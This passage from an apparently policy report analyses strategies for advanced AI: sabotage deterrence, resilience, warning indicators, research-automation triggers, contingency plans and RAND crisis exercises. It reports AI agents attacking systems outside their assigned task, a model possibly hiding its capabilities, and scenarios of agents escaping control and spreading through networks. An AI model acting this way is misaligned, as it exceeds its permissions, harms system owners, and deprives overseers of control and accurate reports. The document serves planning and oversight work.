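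However, a data centre that survives an attack can't retaliate, so the threat of retaliation has to come from the armed forces or other tools. Nuclear weapons make that threat believable for large attacks, but Mueller thinks some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response.

Attacks on AI can also be very cheap. Mueller notes that defences deter an attacker only if attacking costs something. An attack is worth launching if the chance of success, multiplied by the gain, exceeds the cost. Suppose disabling a rival's leading AI project would be worth $100 billion to the attacker. A missile strike that would bring $40 billion of damage in retaliation is worth launching only if its chance of success is above 40 percent, so hardening that cuts the chance from 50 to 5 percent would deter it. A deniable cyberattack that costs $10 million is worth launching at any chance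 above 0.01 percent, so the same hardening would not deter it. Better methods of identifying attackers would help, because an attacker who expects to be caught and punished faces a much higher cost.

Nuclear forces also keep their value longer than AI models do. A submarine-launched missile that could destroy a city in 1970 could still do so five years later, almost regardless of what the other side had built, whereas an AI model may be far behind the frontier after a year. If the leading country's AI were rapidly improving itself, a follower could fall further behind even with all its data centres intact.

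Dispersed, well-defended data centres with their own power supplies are hard for a foreign enemy to disable, but they may also be hard for their own government to shut down if a misaligned system is running on them. Governments could require a tested way to cut off each site. The shutdown system would be an obvious target for saboteurs, so it would need as much protection as the data centres.

### Resilience as a way to compete

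Jackson argues that resilience helps a country compete, starting from Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and are so closely connected that operators have little time to react. Companies are now adding AI agents, which can act faster than people can follow, to systems that already fit this description. In a 2026 Deloitte survey that Jackson cites, only one in five companies using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

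Jackson draws the same distinction as RAND's paper on running the right AI race, between a sprint to advanced AI and a marathon of putting it to use. The country with the largest benefits after costs wins the marathon. Jackson imagines a country that loses the sprint and starts using advanced AI later, but has costs 5 percent lower than the sprint winner's. In two of his four scenarios, that country eventually overtakes the sprint winner.

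The result depends heavily on how much each country loses to accidents and misuse. Suppose advanced AI brings each country benefits worth 100 points a year and the winner starts five years earlier. If the winner loses 98 points a year, it gains a net 2 a year and has 10 when the runner-up starts. The runner-up loses 5% less, or 93.1 points a year, so it gains 6.9 a year and overtakes the winner in just over two years. If the winner loses only 20 points a year, it leads by 400 when the runner-up starts. The runner-up then closes the gap by one point a year and needs 400 years to catch up.

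A small advantage in resilience is therefore decisive only when the damage nearly equals or exceeds the benefits. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when damage is small. His illustration also assumes that the runner-up eventually gets the same benefits from AI as the winner, but a country with a lasting lead might be able to prevent that.

His practical advice doesn't depend on this calculation. He compares AI accidents to fires and wants "firebreaks" to stop them spreading. For example, a supplier could limit how many orders a customer's AI agent can place in an hour, in case it orders thousands of parts instead of one. Operators of power grids and other infrastructure could keep manual controls. Data centres could develop ways to stop one customer's AI without switching off everyone else's.

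But companies may be slow to build firebreaks. After the September 11 attacks, researchers worried that businesses would not pay for protection because a failure at a less careful company could hurt them anyway. Jackson expects the same problem with AI and suggests that companies cooperate or that regional or national authorities take the lead.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, but on the grounds that it suits an uncertain future. They argue that nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI) can undermine resilience.

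Limits on who can offer advanced AI can conflict with cyber defence. Hospitals, banks and water companies need tools to find flaws in their software before attackers do. If a government allowed only two companies to offer the best tools, every defender would depend on those two, and a failure at one of them could expose much of the country at once. If the limits later broke down, many organisations would have little experience of using advanced AI to defend themselves.

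The argument is weaker where defence takes much longer than attack. A company can fix a software flaw in days, but a country needs much longer to develop a vaccine and protect its population. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that if AGI let anyone make a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. Even a few months' delay could then save many lives if governments used the time to prepare. It would be sensible to restrict AI that helps people make pathogens while keeping defensive cyber tools widely available, although the same general model may be good at both.

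### Common ground as a test

Predd and colleagues set two broad conditions, meaningful human agency and stability between states. These are useful mainly for judging whole strategies and do not determine which policies officials should choose.

Mueller observes, for example, that a state could make its threats of retaliation more believable by automating the response so that no human could back down. This might deter an attack, but it would take away from people one of the most important decisions a state can make. Predd and colleagues treat their two conditions as interdependent, so by their standard a government could not justify automated retaliation on the grounds of stability alone.

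### Keeping the peace through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a very different system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded an AI data company.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from openly seeking dominance through superintelligence. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, summarises their first premise as the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination, because its first owner could use it to build still better AI and stronger cyber weapons. The developer might also lose control of it. In either case, they argue, other states would fear for their survival and act before the project was finished.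 Those states might secretly interfere with training runs or, as Delaney describes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, launch cyberattacks or strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this threat with nonproliferation and efforts to stay competitive in AI.

The best-developed criticism comes from RAND. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats four objections from an earlier essay he wrote with Mueller and Iskander Rehman:

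- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible.
- Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.
- A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could then stop them from attacking, so the threat may not deter it from trying.
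- Each side would watch the other so nervously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on both sides knowing that a first strike would fail, while MAIM depends on first strikes that work.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to their critics in AI Frontiers, argues that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI, and that military cyber units prepare attacks on rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect Chinese analysts to understand the strategic importance of AI as well as American ones do. Rehman and his colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because other states can treat a bid for dominance as an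 act of war.

The reply makes it believable that states would prepare for sabotage. The first RAND objection is also weaker than it looks, because a saboteur might delay the leading project by corrupting a single training run, without destroying hundreds of buildings. But a delay of a few months would not end the project, and the attacker would have to keep finding new ways to gain access.

Knowing when to attack is harder. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that reliable observation is more difficult than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Even METR's long investigation of Anthropic left wide uncertainty about how fast the company's models were improving. Foreign spies would usually see less, and their government might have to decide whether to risk a war based on what they saw.

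An international agreement could make the decision easier. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for a moratorium on frontier AI, which signatories would enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. The paper says this proposal assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress early enough to stop smarter-than-human AI, an assumption MAIM also requires. States that signed a moratorium could agree on that level in advance and allow inspections, whereas under MAIM each state would have to guess what level its rivals would tolerate.

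If deterrence failed, the result might be continual sabotage, as in Root's simplest model.

MAIM also conflicts with AGI Rideout. The threat of sabotage works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, while Rideout is meant to make them hard to disable. If both governments made their AI hard to disable, neither could enforce MAIM. Mueller mentions the option of deliberately leaving American AI open to attack to reassure rivals, but he thinks this would be difficult because the industry is large, has many backups, and is mostly owned by private companies.

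### An equilibrium without threats

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Under it, the United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and on emerging dangers, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make society more resilient. The resilience effort includes better cybersecurity and disaster recovery, as well as work on aligning and controlling AI.

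This strategy also needs good intelligence, which Mazarr doubts is available for MAIM, but a mistake would do less harm. If American analysts wrongly concluded that China was close to superintelligence, the government might waste money on defences, but it would not bomb a data centre.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no state ever gains a complete advantage at once. He thinks the more likely danger is a growing series of separate incidents, some serious, in which people misuse AI or lose control of it. The attack on Hugging Face was roughly this kind of event. He accepts that his reasoning could change if a single profound threshold appeared and one side faced strategic defeat.

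### Four difficult futures

The table tests the strategies in four futures. The judgements are rough, and they assume that governments carry out each strategy competently.

| Strategy | Fast takeoff with a lasting lead | Uncontrollable system | Cheap proliferation | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Rideout | Weak if counters come too late | Weak, and may make shutdown harder | Helps against states, less against small groups | Useful, but some of the protection is unnecessary |
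| Jackson's resilience | Weak if followers never get the technology | Contains limited accidents, but not a takeover | Strong while society can recover | Useful against accidents and misuse |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Weak, because it assumes gradual change | Depends on its alignment and control work | Strong while society can recover | Useful, with little need for the promises |
| Sabotage deterrence | Strong if rivals detect the takeoff and can stop it | May stop a foreign project, but not the state's own | Weak, because there are too many targets | Little benefit, and a false alarm could start a war |

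Sabotage deterrence does best in the first column, fast takeoff, because it was designed for that future. But a fast takeoff would leave rivals the least time to notice what was happening and agree on a response, so success is far from certain.

Resilience would still be of some use in a fast takeoff. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect a country from invasion, a follower could become much poorer and less influential than the leader without being conquered. A scholar of international security argues in Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that people tend to overstate the military advantage of getting AGI first, because opponents adapt. Both arguments concern wars between states, and neither is very reassuring if the leader's AI is out of control.

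The case for resilience is clearest if proliferation is cheap. A government can threaten other governments, but not an unidentified person building a weapon at home. Better disease monitoring and cyber defences would help regardless of who attacked. Fearon also thinks the leading states might cooperate on this danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although AI and biology would be much harder to monitor.

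### Whether resilience assumes survivable damage

The futures that Jackson, Mazarr and Mueller plan for largely exclude the most extreme cases. All four of Jackson's scenarios stop short of global destruction or human extinction. Even in the worst, where the damage greatly exceeds the benefits, some countries and companies can survive by preparing well. Mazarr assumes a gradual transition. Mueller wrote in 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. He also set aside the possibility that AI might seize military systems and start wars on its own, which he considered unlikely and avoidable in the near term.

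These assumptions are reasonable for a paper with a limited purpose, but they exclude the futures in which resilience would do worst. Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which makes the assumption about timing look much less safe than it did in 2025. The RAND authors' agreement adds little reassurance because they work closely together. Mueller helped write both Rideout and the critique of MAIM, and Jackson and Frelinger had earlier written together about damaging AI incidents.

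Recovery measures don't help against a disaster that nobody can undo. Suppose the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 2 percent a year. Over 20 years the chance is about 33 percent, and a strategy that halved the damage from every recoverable accident would leave that figure unchanged. Some resilience measures might also lower the annual chance, for example by helping operators stop a misbehaving agent before it copies itself elsewhere. That is prevention, and officials should test it as such. The July attack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked systems outside their assigned task, suggests that officials should not rely on simple limits.

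Mazarr counts prevention, including alignment and control, as "resilience" alongside disaster recovery, which makes the strategy look more robust than it is. A hospital can practise working without its computers this year, but researchers do not yet know how to control a superintelligence. If learning to control one takes longer than building one, the government will have to decide how fast its companies may go, and Frelinger and Mueller's strategy does not restrict the pace.

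## Indicators, warning lists and triggers

A strategy that suits several possible futures still has to change when one of them arrives, so someone has to notice in time which one it is. American intelligence services have worked on a similar problem since the late 1940s, when they began looking for signs that a hostile country was about to attack. Their methods and failures are relevant to AGI.

### How intelligence warning works

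*Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 monograph by Cynthia Grabo, who was a warning analyst for the US Defense Department for 30 years, traces indicator lists to the early Cold War, particularly the Berlin blockade. Analysts listed the steps, or indicators, that a country would probably take before going to war, such as mobilising, moving units out of their bases and requisitioning transport. If the country took one of these steps, analysts had an indication, which suggested war without proving it. After North Korea's attack on the South in June 1950 caught US intelligence agencies largely by surprise, the government set up a committee, which lasted 25 years and met at least weekly to review such signs.

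Grabo calls a warning tactical if it comes when an attack has begun or the attacker can no longer call its forces back, and strategic if it comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would be tactical warning at best. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) similarly argue in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that once people are using a new technology, it may be too late to shape its uses or prepare for its effects.

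Analysts who are convinced of a danger must still get a decision-maker to respond. According to Grabo, the decision-maker must hear the warning, recognize it as one, and trust the analysts enough to act. Proctor (2024), in a study for the National Intelligence University, similarly treats warning as communication meant to prompt an informed response. A government therefore needs not only the signposts of assumption-based planning but also people to watch for them, a way to reach someone with authority, and a decision about what will follow when a signpost appears.

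Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor*, the classic study of the 1941 attack, found that several government agencies each held part of the evidence that it was coming. Some of that evidence was lost among signs that Japan would advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed some of it, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. Evidence about AI is similarly scattered among companies, outside testers and intelligence agencies, and the companies have commercial secrets to protect.

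More information would not necessarily have helped at Pearl Harbor. Grabo believes the United States could have avoided the disaster if it had used all the reconnaissance it already had to search for the Japanese fleet. Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed "a poverty of expectations". In a longer extract in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he adds that surprise includes dangers everyone assumes somebody else is handling. He also says people fail to respond to a crisis until they are sure it has come, which is usually too late.

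Waiting for certainty is a poor plan. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that dividing warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security. Officials who expect an unambiguous warning of AGI probably won't get one, since experts don't agree on what would count as AGI.

### What makes an indicator useful

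A useful indicator must be observable. Grabo notes that analysts can count tanks and aircraft, whereas political decisions are easier to hide and harder to interpret. Outsiders can see a large AI data centre fairly easily, but they usually can't tell what it is being used to train.

The indicator also has to separate one scenario from another. How well it does so depends on how much likelier the sign is in one scenario than in the other:

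odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the scenario is coming true ÷ chance of the sign if it is not)

Suppose companies are 95 percent likely to buy more chips next year if AI is about to take off, and 80 percent likely if it is about to stall. Seeing them buy more chips multiplies the odds of a takeoff by only about 1.2. A sign that was 80 percent likely before a takeoff and 10 percent likely otherwise would multiply the odds by eight. Grabo recommends using Bayes' theorem this way because it makes analysts examine each piece of evidence separately, including pieces that contradict their opinions.

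Reliable measurements can be poor at distinguishing between scenarios. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals of where AI is heading, and forecasts of a particular year as weak ones. But their rating reflects how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts. For example, investors would spend heavily on AI before both a breakthrough and an expensive training run with disappointing results.

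If a government needs six months to secure its most important computer networks, an indicator that gives three months' notice comes too late for that, though it may leave time to rehearse an emergency plan. Economic statistics are usually among the last signs to appear.

Finally, someone must be obliged to act when the sign appears. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has passed professional exams and outgrown tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. Officials could have observed these events, but nobody had decided beforehand what they would mean.

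### The indicators proposed for AGI

The Federation of American Scientists wants signposts for automated research, long periods of autonomous work and AI's contribution to military decisions. Sarma and colleagues tie each of their indicators to a question on which forecasters disagree, such as whether automated research would make AI progress much faster. Sullivan and Feldman describe eight possible worlds and want intelligence agencies to update the odds of each by tracking the pace of frontier AI progress, the speed of copying and changes in Chinese investment. The table combines these proposals and shows which scenarios each indicator helps to distinguish.

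| Indicator | Scenarios it separates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks AI completes alone | Plateau from continued progress | Testers run out of long tasks |
| Share of AI research automated | Takeoff from gradual progress | Only the companies can see it well |
| Speed of copying | Easy catch-up from hard catch-up | Rivals may hide what they have copied |
| Chinese investment in frontier AI | China racing from China concentrating on adoption | The same chips can serve both purposes |
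| Signs of biological weapons work | Dangerous spread of AI from harmless spread | The work may be secret, or have nothing to do with AI |
| Productivity and use of AI | Rapid economic change from slow change | The effects appear late |
| AI acting outside its instructions | Misalignment from controllable AI | Companies may not notice or report it |

No single indicator is enough to identify one of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds. AI working alone for ever longer periods would be evidence against a plateau, but before deciding on export controls, officials would also need to know about copying, Chinese investment and how rivals were catching up. The value of chip controls depends on how rivals catch up.

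Officials can learn little from the first six indicators about whether people can control AI. A government that tracked only these might know how far ahead its companies were and still be surprised if those companies lost control of their models. The reporting channels that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would help, because companies could use them to report "concerning behaviors" as well as incidents. A growing number of serious reports would be a reason to worry, though it would not settle whether people could control a more capable system.

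Analysts can also misread an indicator if they don't know what their own government is doing. Grabo points out that an apparently offensive move may be a defensive reaction. If Washington secretly began a crash AGI programme and Beijing found out, Chinese investment would probably rise. American analysts unaware of the programme might report that China had started a race.

Some indicators can be manipulated. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version. Meta had a reason to score well, but if a high score triggered new regulations, companies would have a reason to score just below the threshold. A misaligned model might also hide what it can do. These possibilities are a reason to keep some tests secret and to compare several indicators, as Sarma and colleagues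 recommend.

### Has AI completed a multiweek software project?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers: AI that can autonomously complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than 50 percent of AI research. Either one, they say, would require planners to revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios. The evidence from 2026 shows that whether either trigger has been met depends heavily on its wording, even though both sound precise.

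METR's time horizon seems the obvious way to test the first trigger. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. The May figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, or about two working days. Two weeks of full-time work is 80 hours, five times that minimum.

Despite that result, the trigger may still have been close, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours. A model able to complete an 80-hour project might have scored about the same. If the true horizon was 16 hours in May and doubled every four months, it would reach 80 hours in a little over nine months, early in 2027. Planners who rely on this measure therefore need longer tasks before then, which are expensive to create because someone has to time people doing them.

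The port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is more direct evidence. Porting software means rewriting it in another form, such as a different programming language. AI ported Bun in 11 days under human supervision. That is less than two weeks, so the task counts as "multiweek" only if it is measured by the time people would have needed, which would very probably have been much longer.

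The supervision is a bigger problem, because the trigger requires AI to work autonomously. A supervisor who only approved the finished code would hardly have affected the result, but one who corrected the plan every morning might have been essential. Porting a program is also easier in one respect than designing a new one, since the original shows what the port should do. And one success does not show how often AI would fail at similar projects.

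The trigger would be clearer if it specified the tasks, the pass mark, how much human help is allowed and who judges the results. A government could, for example, set ten varied projects that independent engineers expect to take a person at least 80 hours each. The trigger would be met if an AI system completed five of them with no human help after the initial instructions, and outside testers accepted the results. Officials might dispute the choice of projects or the pass mark, but they would do so before the test.

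### Has AI automated half of AI research?

The best available figure for the second trigger is Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. This is about half of what the trigger requires, if "led" means the same as "substantially automated".

Whether a laboratory has passed a threshold such as "AI does 50 percent of the research" can depend on what is counted. In a hypothetical laboratory with 100 research tasks, AI writes most of the code for 70, plans and carries out 26 while a person checks the work, and completes five with no human involvement. Someone who counts the coding would say the laboratory has passed 50 percent, while someone who counts only unsupervised work would put it at 5 percent. The unit also matters, because AI could lead half of the tasks but account for only a tenth of the working hours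 if the tasks it leads are mostly short.

The trigger also refers to AI research in general, while Anthropic's figure is for one company. If one company reached 80 percent and the rest of the field stayed at 20, the average might be below the threshold even though the leading company was close to a takeoff. For security purposes, the highest figure at any leading company is probably more useful than the average.

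The table applies several readings of both triggers to the evidence.

| Reading of the trigger | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes one software project that would take people weeks, with supervision | Port of Bun | Probably met |
| AI completes such projects without supervision | The port had supervisors | Not shown |
| AI completes half of a varied set of such projects | METR's tasks are too short | Unknown |
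| AI leads over half of one company's research, with supervision | 26 percent at Anthropic in August | Not met in August |
| AI automates over half of research across the field | One company's estimate | Unknown |

Research speed offers a rough cross-check. If AI did half of a company's research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go twice as fast. By the same arithmetic, Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 would correspond to automating about 41 percent of its research. The conversion is crude, because a shortage of computing power can slow research and AI can help people work faster without taking over their tasks. But it gives some reason to think that Anthropic was not far from the threshold.

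Self-reporting makes this trigger harder to trust, especially when a company's own models rate the work, as Anthropic's did. The company might gain from a high figure if it impressed investors or supported its case for slowing the industry down, and from a low one if it helped avoid new rules. Sarma and colleagues say the companies are best placed to measure automation but may not want to do so alone, because of competition and worries about regulation. They suggest common standards, through voluntary commitments or agreements to share information with the government.

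Outside evaluators could check such figures by taking a random sample of research tasks and applying a fixed definition to each. They would need access to internal records, which is hard to get even when a company cooperates, as the redactions in METR's investigation of Anthropic showed. A government that wants to use this trigger should negotiate access first and agree on what will happen if a company refuses.

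An official who looks only at the 50 percent threshold could also miss how fast Claude's share of the work is rising, which is more important evidence. The share had been below 1 percent as recently as February. It would pass 50 percent in early 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of points each month, or before the end of 2026 if it followed an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does. Two figures from one company are a weak basis for a forecast, but an increase that fast is already a good reason to revisit plans that assume AGI will arrive late.

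### When most alarms are false

Even a good indicator can produce mostly false alarms if the event it detects is unlikely. In a hypothetical example, suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance of a dangerous jump in AI capabilities within a year. Their indicator gives an alarm in 80 percent of cases when a jump is coming and in 10 percent of cases when one is not.

In 1,000 such situations, the jump would be coming in 50, and the indicator would give an alarm in 40 of them. In the other 950 it would give 95 false alarms. So only 40 of the 135 alarms would be right:

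chance that an alarm is right = 40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent

Officials should take the alarm seriously even though it is probably false, because the chance of a jump is now 30 percent rather than 5 percent given the alarm. Grabo thinks that if analysts had reported in early December 1941 that there was even a 10 percent chance of a Japanese attack, the United States would probably have dispersed its fleet at Pearl Harbor.

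As with any hedge, what officials should do depends on the cost of each response. Suppose the alarm raises the chance of the jump from 5 to 30 percent, and three responses would each avert $100 billion of damage if the jump came. A $3 billion response breaks even at a 3 percent chance, so the government should have paid for it before the alarm. A $20 billion response was not worth buying at 5 percent but is at 30. A $40 billion response is still too expensive at 30 percent. The alarm changes only the decision about the $20 billion response, so planners should prepare triggers for responses of that kind.

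This calculation leaves out the harm a response might do if the alarm were false. When seven alarms in ten are false, a government should check its backups, bring in more evaluators and ask companies for information, but it should not sabotage a rival's data centres. Grabo warns that a large mobilisation may deter an attack but can also provoke one.

Officials can look for a second sign before doing anything drastic. If another indicator were equally accurate and independent of the first, two alarms would raise the chance to about 77 percent. But AI indicators are seldom independent, because one new model may lengthen the tasks AI can complete and also increase the share of research that AI leads. An analyst who counts that shared evidence twice will be too confident. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) treats the choice between alerting a leader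 and waiting for more evidence as a decision that depends partly on whether the signals are correlated.

A stricter indicator would give fewer false alarms but miss more real jumps. If it detected half of the real jumps and gave a false alarm in only 2 percent of the cases without one, about 57 percent of its alarms would be right. It would also miss 25 of the 50 real jumps, up from 10. This tradeoff might be acceptable for a trigger that activates emergency powers but not for one that only calls a meeting.

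Long warning lists create a similar problem. If a list has ten independent indicators, each with a 10 percent chance of a false alarm each time the list is checked, 65 percent of checks will produce at least one false alarm. Officials who see false alarms that often will soon stop reading the list.

A correct warning can seem false when the event it predicts is postponed. Grabo describes how Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Many of the warnings were correct when analysts issued them, but after so many seemed to have failed, France and the Netherlands did not alert their forces for the attack in May 1940. Something similar could happen with AGI if a company delayed a training run or a government briefly slowed development. Before calling an alarm false, an official should find out whether the danger has passed or has only been delayed.

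Hit rates would be hard to estimate for AGI, which has no past cases, but rough numbers may still be better than words. Grabo reports that terms such as "possibly" and "probably" mean quite different probabilities to different people, even colleagues who have discussed the same evidence at length. If an analyst says "30 percent", a minister at least has a specific estimate to dispute.

### Automatic reviews, not automatic responses

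Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers but warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a strategic response. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts will disagree about their significance, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger automatically starts a review and officials then choose the response.

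The weakness of this approach is that a review can become another way to delay. Schelling lists procrastination and decisions prolonged by internal disagreement among the causes of surprise. Planners could reduce this danger by setting a short deadline for the review and naming the official who must decide. They could also make a few cheap, reversible steps automatic, such as placing testers on call. If the official decides to do nothing more, a written explanation would help later reviewers check whether the reasoning still holds.

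Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s, and want governments to track several indicators in real time. Frequent checks bring more false alarms, which is another reason to keep the first response small. Grabo writes that the best warnings usually come from people who have studied a problem for weeks or months, not from those reading the latest reports. She wants some analysts to do nothing but examine indications in depth. For AGI, this could be a small permanent team that records odd incidents and failed predictions between crises.

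### Twelve weeks to report an intrusion

A warning can take months to reach a government even when the event is clear. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

The intrusion went undiscovered for at least six weeks. The report then took at least another ten days, and possibly almost six weeks, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. To shorten the first delay, companies need to monitor their agents and search the logs for activity outside the assigned task. To shorten the second, they need a reporting deadline and someone responsible for meeting it.

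A reporting law may only shorten the delay between discovering an incident and reporting it. For example, the 72-hour deadline in the proposed FRONTIER Act would not make companies discover incidents sooner if the clock started at discovery. Such a rule could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless it also required them to monitor their agents.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings range from complete failure to full success. The Medicare report came far too late to help Australian officials stop the intrusion, but it was not a complete failure by this standard, because they could still investigate and look for similar intrusions. If OpenAI had noticed the intrusion in June, the company might also have had some warning about its agents before they attacked Hugging Face in July.

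The case also raises the question of whom a company should warn. If American companies had to report only to the US government, Australia would depend on that government to pass on the warning, and US officials might first withhold details they considered too sensitive to share. Governments could avoid this by requiring a company to notify its own regulator and, at the same time, the country whose systems an agent has entered.

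## Contingency plans and crisis exercises

Even with timely warning, a government needs a contingency plan so that it can respond at once. Most of the American lists described earlier recommend such plans for AGI, and Mitre has urged the US government to prepare for contingencies such as losing control of an AI system. These recommendations don't include the plans themselves, which are much harder to write.

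### What a usable plan contains

A usable plan specifies the event that triggers it, who decides, the legal authority to act, the resources, the first steps and the conditions for stopping. The table compares vague and usable wording for an invented case in which AI agents escape their developer's control and spread to a commercial data centre.

| Part | Recommendation to have a plan | Usable plan |
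|---|---|---|
| Event | Loss of control of an AI system | Agents are running on computers their developer has no right to use, and the developer has failed to stop them within four hours |
| Decision-maker | The government | A named official, and a deputy who decides if nobody can reach that official within 30 minutes |
| Legal authority | Appropriate powers | A law, or a contract signed in advance, that obliges the data centre's owner to disconnect it on request |
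| Resources | Sufficient expertise | Twelve engineers on call, a budget, and phones that don't rely on the affected networks |
| First steps | A coordinated response | Move the hospitals that use the data centre to backup systems, copy the agents' logs, disconnect the site and warn other developers |
| Stopping | – | Reconnect after independent testers have found no trace of the agents for three days. The power to disconnect lapses after 14 days unless the legislature renews it |

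A plan can fail if any one part is missing. Without legal authority, officials would have to persuade the owner to shut down a profitable business. Even if they could order the shutdown, they would need engineers to tell whether it had worked.

Planners can easily forget to set stopping conditions because they tend to think about how a crisis begins. Suppose keeping the site disconnected costs its customers $20 million a day, and reconnecting it while agents are still there would cause $1 billion of damage. Another day of searching is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a mistaken reconnection by more than 2 percentage points. The first few days would probably meet that standard, but the tenth might not. Without a rule, an official who fears blame for reconnecting too soon may keep the site offline for weeks.

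A contingency plan for a specific event may not fit the one that happens. A plan for one data centre would be little help if AI agents had already spread to thousands of them. Exercises are an inexpensive way to find such gaps before a crisis.

### How the Infinite Potential exercises work

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which use a format called Infinite Potential, present participants with invented crises and record what they wish they had prepared. RAND's researchers use this approach because they expect the US government to develop AGI policy mainly in response to crises rather than in advance.

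An exercise lasts two hours, requires no preparation and usually has 10 to 16 players. They often play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in emergencies. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis. They then discuss options from their fictional staff and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Afterwards they reconsider their first response. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand.

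Notetakers record the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or prepared plans, that players thought necessary. They note both what players ask for and what the discussion implies they would need. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then look for patterns across several runs of the same scenario.

According to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 exercises by late 2025, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of playing time. That works out at 13 or 14 players per exercise. RAND's later reports overlap, so readers can't add up their numbers. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, and a separate report on economic and social effects also draws on 26. Both reports include games that used a scenario called Business and Civil Society.

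The players see a list of options but no finished plan, so the exercises can suggest which plans are missing but don't test whether a particular plan would work.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a loss-of-control exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

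The players' advice depended largely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, players in every run suggested investing in faster ways to trace AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted to be able to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

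Meanwhile, the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, and called these "no-regret". They proposed strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues also use the term "attribution agnostic", which is more accurate because some of these steps could still be regretted. Isolating a data centre may be the right kind of response to any attacker and still do more harm than good, for example if a hospital depends on it. The players asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures.

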